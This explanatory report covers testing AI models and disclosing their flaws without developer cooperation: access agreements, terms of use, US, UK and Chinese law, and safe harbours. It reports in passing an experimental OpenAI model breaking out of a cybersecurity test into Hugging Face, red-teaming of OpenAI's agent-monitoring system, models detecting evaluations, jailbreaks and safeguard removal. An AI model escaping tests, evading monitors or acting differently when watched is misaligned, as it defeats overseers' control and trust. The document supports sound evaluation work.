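# Testing AI models and disclosing their flaws without the developer's cooperation

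## What testing without the developer's agreement involves

Independent evaluation of an AI model means testing by a person or organization outside the company that built it (the developer), followed by some kind of report. Some of this work is done under an access agreement, a contract in which the developer lets the evaluator test on stated terms, but much of it is done without one. A doctoral student with an ordinary paid account, a government institute that downloads a foreign model, and a security firm that probes a chatbot on its own initiative can all start without the developer's agreement, and the developer may first learn of the test when the results arrive. A developer counts as uncooperative if it offers no access agreement, leaves reports unanswered, or forbids or obstructs outside testing.

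How much an evaluator can test alone depends mostly on how the developer distributes the model. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface (API) without receiving a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, sell their strongest models this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Hall explains in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that companies with proprietary models can restrict use and change safeguards as new risks appear, whereas users of open weights can modify the model and remove its safeguards. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla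 report that Hall cites.

The company behind a hosted model can close an evaluator's account or replace the model overnight, but weights the evaluator has downloaded stay the same, and no one can revoke them. The company may also run service filters, which are programs that screen questions and answers and don't come with the downloaded weights. A test of the hosted version therefore measures the model together with any filters, while a test of the weights measures the model alone, so the results of one don't carry over to the other.

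The evaluator looks for flaws, meaning any properties of a model that create a risk of harm. A vulnerability is one kind of flaw, a weakness in software or a service that an attacker can exploit. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking control of two employee accounts. The weakness that Hacktron exploited was a conventional vulnerability, and would have been one at any software company. The same summer, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Any weakness in Hugging Face's defences that let the model in was a vulnerability. The model's own conduct, which no outside attacker directed, was a flaw in the broader sense, and fixing Hugging Face's defences would not have corrected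 it.

Whether a flaw concerns security determines who will accept a report of it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom of telling a product's maker first and publishing after a set time or a fix, was developed for software security flaws. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that developers that pay rewards for reported bugs in their AI systems often limit the rewards to security. The paper also lists bad mental health advice and non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms that general-purpose AI already causes. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to distressed users may therefore have a serious finding that no reward programme covers.

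### What an access agreement gives and costs

Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by how closely the evaluator is tied to the company. Their categories are in-house testing, research under contract and research without a contract, with grey areas throughout. As of late 2026, the best-documented contract work is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have also given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use.

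Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or commercial rivals, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. The six METR staff got company equipment and desks. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had said that embedded evaluators can watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to employees directly. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. However, Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes'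 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Redactions can cover much more than "certain sensitive findings." METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on that material. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but can't check the uncertain part, which is how METR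 interpreted the evidence.

Such agreements don't necessarily prevent evaluators from publishing criticism. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with a veto might well have blocked that second judgment. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. The conditions of access seem to depend on the subject, and how fast a company's research is speeding up is close to its most valuable secret.

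OpenAI also took part in METR's exercise of February and March, and it let a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety group, spend three weeks attacking its internal system for detecting misbehaving agents. METR's *Updates* list this work under October 2026. An agreement that covers a single system may restrict an evaluator more than redactions do, because it sets in advance which questions the evaluator can pursue with the company's help.

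Access from the developer brings other problems. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use codenames for it. The developer may also fund the evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, though Anthropic holds that pooled or government money would be better. The newsletter Transformer argued in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that testing before release is of limited use if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the company has no obligation to heed them.

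### What the evaluator without an agreement lacks

Most obviously, an evaluator without the developer's agreement cannot test unreleased versions. METR lists evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from before their release, which no outsider could have run. Outsiders get access to a hosted model only when the public does, and by then any flaw is already in the version people are using. They cannot test models that a developer runs only inside the company.

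If a hosted model declines to help with an attack on a computer network, an outside tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. A developer can settle this by switching the safeguards off for a trusted tester. Without that, refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in of summer 2026, American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. With open weights, the evaluator can remove the safeguards without the developer's help, but still lacks the developer's "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model run code or open files. A substitute harness may make the model look weaker or safer than it is in the product.

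Outside testers also lack access to the developer's logs, which can show how often a failure occurs in real use and whether internal monitoring caught it. They probably notice this loss least, since they never see what the logs contain. METR and Redwood employees found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system by attacking it, whereas outsiders cannot even establish that such a system is running.

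The outsider also lacks a named contact, a person who can reproduce the flaw, ask for details and confirm a repair.

The one real advantage of testing without the developer's agreement is that nobody else sets the question, has a right to redact the answer or asks for a delay. An evaluator who buys an ordinary account has to accept the terms of use, which can be restrictive, but can publish the full evidence, whereas a team embedded with the developer may have to replace some of it with a description of what was left out.

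### Degrees of non-cooperation

Whether a developer cooperates depends at least as much on its relationship with the evaluator as on the company itself, and a developer's nationality is a poor predictor. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let METR test their internal systems. But Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that while some providers offer special access for defensive security research, academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.

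The mildest form of non-cooperation is the lack of any real safety contact. Longpre and Appel write that many companies simply offer an email address, which gives an evaluator no good way to report a flaw anonymously or follow it through to its repair. It is somewhat worse when no one answers the email. An American start-up with a handful of engineers can leave a report unread as easily as a large Chinese company whose staff don't handle English mail. The sender can't tell whether the company has neglected the report, is staying silent on legal advice, or is already fixing the flaw.

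A developer's terms of use may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, cover most systematic testing. Safe harbours, which are promises not to pursue good-faith researchers, are meant to solve this problem. A Chinese developer that gives away its model's weights can still include such clauses in the terms for its own hosted service, so it may allow testing of the downloaded model while restricting testing of the same model on its service.

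Some developers exclude whole countries. OpenAI began to block API traffic from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Some Chinese services accept only a mainland phone number at sign-up, which keeps out most foreign evaluators without any stated policy against them.

An openly hostile developer may retaliate by closing a tester's account, threatening legal action or suing. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, an American image-generation company, banned Southen's account during their tests. A Chinese developer can also ban accounts on its own platform.

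### Who tests, and what binds them

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release with the companies' consent, and can download and test open-weight models without it. Nonprofits like METR depend on grants and their reputations. University groups usually have less money but more freedom to publish. Security companies like Hacktron look for vulnerabilities partly because a well-publicized break-in attracts customers. Rival developers have ample skill and computing power, and an obvious interest in the result. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement in 2025, but a rival can also test without the developer's consent.

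Such testing also happens outside the West. Researchers with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote roughly 100 pages assessing about 20 Chinese and Western models, and the newsletter Import AI judged their findings similar to those of Western laboratories.

These evaluators' obligations come from law, contract, professional custom and ethics. Law applies to anyone in its jurisdiction, with or without an agreement, and a test that crosses a border can fall under two legal systems at once. Contractual obligations are those the evaluator has accepted, such as terms of use, a licence for the weights or a funder's conditions. They also include secrecy promises to other developers, which remain in force when the evaluator tests a company that has promised nothing. Professional custom includes practices such as telling the developer about a flaw before anyone else. Ethical obligations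 extend to people outside these arrangements, such as the user of a flawed product or the owner of a server that a test disturbs.

Law, licence terms, custom and ethics can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a researcher downloads a model, runs it offline and finds a short prompt that reliably draws out dangerous instructions. The law of the researcher's country may well permit the test, and the licence may too. Researchers customarily tell the developer first, but this developer has no channel for receiving reports. Whether to publish the prompt is then almost entirely an ethical question, and it is hard because every existing copy of the model will still respond to the prompt.

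### The public record on Chinese models

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis reported figures on how little some developers publish. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

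| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published result that matches a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 13 releases left over presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that the researchers could tie to a particular model.

The researchers who made the count caution that companies could have run tests in private. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry, invites Chinese companies to register for its own safety assessments, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in the translator's newsletter ChinAI. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without mentioning any safety evaluations before deployment, *The problem with DeepSeek*, published in Transformer, acknowledged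 that the company might have done them without publishing the results. The count also gives a minor variant from 2021 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026, and it includes no Western figures for comparison. It measures what Chinese developers publish and is weak evidence of how carefully they test.

An unpublished test is of little use to someone deciding whether to build on one of these models, because nobody outside can check its method or learn which version it covered. Many of the models are open-weight, so when a flaw surfaces after launch, other people already have copies that the developer cannot fix. Longpre and Appel add that flaws often transfer between similar systems, so the makers and users of several other models can learn about possible flaws from a test of one neglected model. Outside testers have begun to add to the public record, but their results can be hard to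 interpret. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated, so even a clean result needs further checking.

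## Checking what terms of use and domestic law allow

Whether an outsider may run a test depends largely on whose computer runs the model. In an ordinary safety test, an evaluator writes 500 requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for a harassing message or for instructions to commit a crime. A script sends them and saves the answers, and the evaluator counts how often the model complied. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can run this test on a downloaded copy of the weights, through the developer's API, or through a host, another company that runs the model on its servers for customers.

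| Where the model runs | Contract that binds the evaluator | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own computers | Licence that comes with the weights | Very little, if the licence is permissive |
| Developer's servers | Developer's terms of use | Account ban, claim for breach of contract, remote risk of prosecution |
| A host's servers | Host's terms of use | Ban or claim by the host, remote risk of prosecution |

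### Testing downloaded weights

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences in common use. Moonshot based the licence for its Kimi K2 model on the same text. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces the central grant, which lets anyone with a copy deal in it "without restriction", including by using, modifying and publishing it. Moonshot's one addition, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. An evaluator is unlikely to reach either threshold. Under these licences, an evaluator can send the 500 requests, remove the safeguards by further training and publish the results without asking the developer.

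Moonshot released the weights of K2's successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026. A developer can change its licence between releases, so an evaluator can't assume that K2's terms apply to K3. The safe course is to read the licence file that comes with the download and keep a copy with the results.

Researchers who test a large model may have to accept a second contract besides its licence. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, which is more than most university groups can run on their own hardware. Groups that rent machines from a cloud company accept its acceptable-use rules, which may restrict harmful content even if the model's licence permits it.

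Criminal law also applies to tests run on a private machine. In the UK, for example, making sexual images of children with AI is an offence, and an evaluator who asks an image model for them risks committing that offence if the model complies.

### Using the developer's API

DeepSeek's hosted service has much tighter rules than its weights. Under the terms of use that DeepSeek (2026) updated on 27 March, users promise not to "generate, express or promote" ten kinds of content, including discriminatory content, anything that may harass or upset another person, and instructions for a criminal offence. A safety test therefore breaches the terms more clearly when the model performs worse. An evaluator who sends 500 requests for such content has arguably generated none of it if the model refuses them all, but has broken the promise 40 times if the model complies with 40.

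Users who publish DeepSeek's outputs must label them as AI-generated. They also must not spread any that break the usage rules, which seems to rule out an appendix of harmful answers. An evaluator can mostly avoid this problem by publishing counts and shortened examples.

Some clauses are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's terms list attempts to "probe, scan, or test vulnerabilities in the software system or network without permission" among threats to security. Asking a chatbot for a harassing message probably doesn't count, because it tests the model's behavior rather than the software or the network. But the same part of the terms also covers attacks on "models" and the automatic copying of content, and the evaluator's script does save every answer. On the other hand, DeepSeek permits the use of outputs for academic research that complies with the terms, and APIs exist to let scripts send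 requests. A researcher could reasonably argue from this that the testing is allowed, but the argument might not help much in practice, since DeepSeek reserves the right to judge violations itself.

The API has separate terms, which DeepSeek (2025) last updated in January 2025, and they prevail where the two documents conflict. They allow the company to close an account and prohibit re-registration without notice, and to announce publicly what it has done. It can also report suspected illegal activity to the authorities and claim its losses from the user, including travel expenses and the cost of collecting evidence. Mainland Chinese law governs any dispute, and a lawsuit goes to a court with jurisdiction over DeepSeek's registered office. For an evaluator with no assets in China and no plans to go there, an account ban is far more likely than legal action.

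American developers restrict testing too. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, company policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. (A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its safeguards should prevent.)

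Anthropic has a policy that lets outsiders look for security vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes the condition that researchers do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove that such potential vulnerability exists." That makes sense for a server vulnerability, where one successful intrusion proves the flaw exists and a second only adds risk. But a safety test usually has to measure how often a model fails, and an evaluator who stopped at the first bad answer couldn't tell whether the model would give one bad answer in 500 or 200. Anthropic also asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

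### Using another company's host

If a host runs weights it downloaded under the MIT licence, the developer has no contract with the evaluator and no account to close. The host's terms govern the test, and the host may also block some requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft did so in 2024.

Other companies build their products on the developer's API instead of running the model themselves. DeepSeek's API terms make such a company responsible for managing its users' behavior and for third parties' claims that arise when any user of its account breaks the terms. The company therefore has a financial reason to cut off anyone who sends 500 harmful requests. A marketplace such as OpenRouter can offer the same model from several companies, so the evaluator needs to find out which one handled the requests.

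A developer's permission to test a model does not bind other companies that host copies of it. HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report bugs, raised this problem in a US copyright proceeding. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes how the owner of an AI system might take part in a research programme while the companies hosting it do not. A host that welcomes research can also permit tests on its own servers whatever the developer thinks of them, and this may be the most useful arrangement when the developer won't cooperate.

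The harm from losing an account can outweigh the value of the test. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies for security researchers, told the Copyright Office that platforms may ban email addresses, IP addresses and credit cards. At a university, such a ban could easily affect colleagues who had no part in the test. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues say in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* that the risk of losing access alone may deter researchers who need the same account for other work.

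### When a breach of terms could be a crime

Breaking a contract normally leads to a lawsuit at worst, but American researchers have also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed one's authorized access, and it lets injured companies sue. If a website's terms determine who has authorization, anyone who breaks them might be committing a crime.

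Two rulings have weakened that reading. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to check for discrimination, and feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. A federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not enough to violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who used his valid login to search a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that using permitted access for a bad purpose is not a crime under that provision.

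An evaluator who pays for an account and sends requests through the API is using access that the company sold. That should keep most safety tests outside the Act, but the Supreme Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. Neither ruling protects someone who borrows a stolen API key, gets into other customers' data or brings down a server with traffic. Coming back after a ban is also risky. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

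Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the CFAA. HackerOne (2025) told the US government that the policy does not explicitly cover tests for toxic content, unintended outcomes and other harms outside security. Whether it covers the test with 500 requests could depend on the evaluator's method. An evaluator who uses jailbreaks to get past a model's safeguards can plausibly call the work security research, but that claim is much weaker if the model writes a harassing message when asked in plain English.

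Even so, prosecution seems unlikely for someone who only sends requests from a paid account. A private lawsuit seems more likely, and the Justice Department's policy does not bind companies. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI sought dismissal by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

British evaluators cannot rely on *Van Buren*. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person entitled to control it has not consented. A developer that sells an account has consented to some use, and its terms of use are the obvious evidence of the limits of that consent. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for research, so a good motive did not excuse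 unauthorised access. Each EU country has its own computer-crime statutes, and an evaluator has to check which apply.

### Copyright law and safeguards

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Those works include software, so researchers worried that bypassing a chatbot's safeguards might break the law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have an exemption, and in the 2024 round a petitioner asked for one for research into bias in generative AI. Academics and industry groups asked for it to also cover research into other harmful outputs.

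The Register recommended refusing, but mostly for reasons that suit researchers. She accepted that their use of the software was probably non-infringing. What they had failed to prove was that section 1201 stood in their way. The U.S. Copyright Office went through the barriers that they had listed:

- **Accounts.** Most district courts have held that someone who logs in with valid credentials is not circumventing anything, even without authorization. The Register applied this to researchers who open new accounts or break a platform's terms. She added in a footnote that this was "not an approval of this conduct." Hacking the login system itself could still violate section 1201.
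- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. In the Register's view they do not control access in the sense of the statute, because all they require is that the user refrain from doing something. A script that slows down when it gets an error message is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
- **Safeguards in the model.** The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office also put jailbreak prompts outside section 1201.

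The researchers had said that the risk of losing an account might be enough to deter people. The Register counted this against them, as a sign that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their platforms. A lawyer for the opponents had made the same argument at the hearing, saying that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability."

A researcher who receives a threat under section 1201 can now cite this decision in reply, but it is not an exemption, and a court could disagree with it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security is probably still illegal. The decision matters less for downloaded weights. Circumvention means acting without the copyright owner's authority, and the MIT licence gives users the right to modify what they download. An evaluator who removes a model's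 safeguards under that licence therefore faces little risk under section 1201.

The next round of exemptions has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. If the Librarian agrees, security researchers will keep their exemption until October 2030. The Office has grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March.

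Anyone who wants an exemption for AI research still has to supply the proof that was missing in 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) repeats the statutory test that the prohibition on circumvention must itself harm lawful uses or be likely to do so within three years. After the 2024 decision, supporters would probably need to cite research that actually circumvents an access control, such as work on an encrypted model. Even if a petition succeeded, a company could still ban the researcher's account.

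### Legal risks from publishing

Publishing the results carries its own legal risks, and some of them apply even to a test on the evaluator's own computer.

Software companies have long used contracts to stop customers from publishing performance tests. The database industry calls these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose 1980s benchmark made Oracle's database look slow. DeepSeek's API terms contain no such clause, and the MIT licence doesn't restrict publication of results. An evaluator should still check the terms of every developer or host whose service the test uses.

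A developer might also use a general breach of its terms to attack a report it dislikes. Elon Musk's company X tried this against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had criticized X for leaving disinformation online. CCDH had collected posts automatically, and X sued in July 2023, claiming among other things that this breached its terms of service. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that it "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*).

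In *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, sets out an argument that an AI evaluator could use. The institute and others had told the court that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover damages for harm to their reputations. An AI developer that sued over 500 API requests would face the same objection, because the requests themselves would cost it almost nothing and any serious loss would come from customers who had read the report.

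DeepSeek's own API terms may keep it from suing a tester for lost profits or goodwill, because they exclude such claims by either side. But the newer terms of use make an exception for losses from intentional conduct, and a safety test is intentional. The CCDH ruling is not much of a guarantee either, because a district court's decision does not bind other courts, and the nonprofit spent eight months as a defendant before it won.

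An evaluator's defamation risk depends heavily on where the company sues. In the United States, a company that sues over a report on a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the statement was false, while in England and Ireland the publisher has to prove that it was true. American evaluators may be sued abroad. X has also sued Media Matters, an American watchdog, in Ireland over an allegedly defamatory article, and a federal judge in California ordered a halt to the Irish case. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that an appeals court lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to bring the dispute to California.

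The wording of a report can reduce this risk. An evaluator with complete records can prove that a named version of a model complied with 40 of 500 requests on a certain date, but would find it much harder to prove that the developer "ignores safety". The accusation also adds little for a reader who has the figures.

### Why developers keep restrictive terms

Developers have reasons for restricting tests. Longpre and colleagues accept that companies mean the terms to deter malicious users, and that such users are hard to tell from researchers. A criminal seeking instructions for a crime and an evaluator testing whether the model will give them can look identical in a company's logs. An exemption for anyone who claimed to be doing research would be easy to abuse. DeepSeek also states that it reviews users' behaviour to meet legal requirements, so a Chinese developer may feel that it has little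 choice.

Companies also have less respectable reasons for not supporting outside testing. Stanford HAI attributes the lack of support to their fear of exposing flaws in their products. Klyman and colleagues describe risk-averse legal teams, and report that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. A company lawyer gains little by promising not to sue, and may be blamed if someone abuses the promise.

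Researchers are hard to recognize, which is a good reason to monitor accounts and suspend any that look dangerous, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear appeals. Criminals don't obey terms of use, so a ban on testing mainly stops people who would have reported what they found.

### Safe harbours and their limits

Researchers have asked developers to offer safe harbours. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues published a proposal along with an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates eventually signed. Longpre's group had reviewed seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none comprehensively protected outside research. OpenAI, Google and Meta gave security researchers some legal protection, but it generally covered only traditional problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted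 in good faith.

The proposal has two parts: a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbour, in which it promises not to close the researcher's account or obstruct the work by other technical means. The technical promise matters because a researcher can be safe from lawsuits and still have no way to run the test. It is also harder to keep, since the company has to recognize a researcher before its automatic systems react. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could help by reviewing applications in advance or suspensions afterwards.

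This pressure has had some effect. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after it saw an early draft of the proposal. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed deliberate stress tests of its API but made no explicit legal promise.

HackerOne launched a similar scheme in 2026, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which covers research into safety and unexpected behaviour as well as security. CyberScoop reports that companies that join promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim over authorized research. This is better than a promise not to sue alone, because the developer would also support an evaluator threatened by a host or business customer. Companies that join can show a banner on their HackerOne profile.

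None of this helps if the developer refuses to take part, because a voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it. The companies most willing to make one are probably also those least likely to sue. Longpre and colleagues would also protect only researchers who follow the company's own policy for disclosing vulnerabilities, and an uncooperative developer may not have one. For example, fully following HackerOne's rules while testing DeepSeek's API would not protect an evaluator against legal action by DeepSeek.

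A cloud company that adopted both kinds of safe harbour could cover tests of any open-weight model on its servers, even if the model's developer never replies to messages. Its protection would not extend to the developer's own app, which has its own filters and is often the version the public uses.

### What the state could do instead

The Justice Department could make the quickest change by widening its charging policy to cover good-faith AI research outside security, as HackerOne has urged. Neither Congress nor any developer would have to approve it. The change would remove the remaining fear of federal prosecution, which matters to a university's lawyers even if the risk is small. But a charging policy only guides federal prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it. Companies could still sue researchers or close their accounts.

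A statute could go further. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, would create a safe harbour for research on social media. Klyman and colleagues thought it probably left out generative AI services such as OpenAI's API and Microsoft's cloud, and asked Congress to include them. According to Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, a later paper by Longpre and others makes the stronger recommendation that providers be required to offer safe harbours.

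To help in the case of the 500 requests, such a law would have to bar civil claims under the CFAA as well as prosecutions, make contract terms unenforceable where they forbid good-faith testing or publication, and give researchers a way to challenge an account ban. The hardest part to draft would be the definition of good faith, because it has to exclude criminals without also excluding students who make honest mistakes. Whatever the definition, a court would decide who meets it, which is better for researchers than a policy that leaves the decision to the company they have criticized.

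The law would work best against companies with offices and customers in the country that passed it. Congress could require a foreign developer to accept outside testing as a condition of selling its service in the United States, but the developer might leave the market instead. No American statute would stop DeepSeek from suing in a Chinese court under the terms the evaluator accepted.

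## Checking foreign law, sanctions and export controls

Members of the same team can be subject to different rules when they work across borders. Suppose a British university group tests an open-weight model from Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, with a co-author in California and a doctoral student who has gone home to Shanghai. The model complies with 40 of 500 harmful requests. The group also finds that Zhipu's software for running the model has a vulnerability that lets an attacker take over the computer. Chinese law limits whom the student may tell about the vulnerability, and American export law may limit what the Californian can send to Zhipu. The British members are the least restricted, unless they travel to China.

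### China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities

In July 2021 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), its internet regulator and its police ministry issued joint rules on vulnerabilities in "network products", which include both hardware and software. The rules took effect that September. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* gives their status as in force, and the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists their best-known provision, a two-day deadline for reporting to the state. The main articles are these:

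| Article | Main rule |
|---|---|
| 4 | Nobody may illegally collect, sell or publish information about vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Makers, network operators and collection platforms must keep a reporting channel open and save its logs for at least six months |
| 7 | Makers must check and fix vulnerabilities, and file them with MIIT within two days |
| 9 | Finders may not publish before a fix, release attack tools, or send undisclosed vulnerabilities abroad except to the maker |
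| 10 | Platforms that collect vulnerability reports must register with MIIT |

Article 4 is less sweeping than some English summaries suggest. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* leaves out the word "illegally", which makes Article 4 look like a ban on collecting any vulnerabilities. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by the lawyers Duan and Xie of the Beijing firm Han Kun, includes the word. On their reading, research is lawful and Article 9 sets most of the limits.

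Under Article 7 of the *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (translated by Mok, 2021), the maker's duties begin "upon discovering or being informed" of a vulnerability, so an email from the British group would start Zhipu's two-day deadline. If nobody answers, the group can cite a Chinese maker's legal duty to keep a channel open for such reports. A maker that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), which would be trivial for a large AI company.

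Article 9 sets no deadline after which a finder may publish. Security researchers elsewhere usually set a fixed embargo, but under the Chinese rules a maker that never repairs its product can delay publication forever. A finder who thinks the public needs to know sooner must assess the case with the maker and report it to MIIT and the police ministry, which decide on publication. The limit may be tighter for hosted models. Duan and Xie list a separate ban on publishing details of vulnerabilities in systems that network operators are currently using, and they mention no exception once a fix exists. Finders also may not deliberately exaggerate a risk, and they need police approval to publish anything about a product's vulnerabilities during "major national events".

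The ban on sending information abroad causes the most trouble for an international team. If the student in Shanghai discovers the takeover vulnerability, she is allowed to tell Zhipu, but probably not her supervisor in Britain. She could tell a foreign company about a vulnerability in that company's product, because the ban exempts the maker. The exemption doesn't cover foreign coordinators, the neutral bodies that pass reports between finders and makers. A group with a member in China should decide before testing who will look for vulnerabilities, and keep that work and its shared files away from the member in China.

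It is less clear whether the rules bind the British members. Article 2 refers to makers and operators within China and then to people who find, collect or publish vulnerabilities, but it is unclear whether those people must be in China too. China is unlikely to pursue a foreigner who never goes there. For people within its reach, Duan and Xie describe up to 15 days' detention and fines of up to a million yuan in serious cases of illegal collection or publication that fall short of a crime. China has since amended the statute behind many of these penalties, so readers should check the 2021 figures against the version of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* in force since January 2026.

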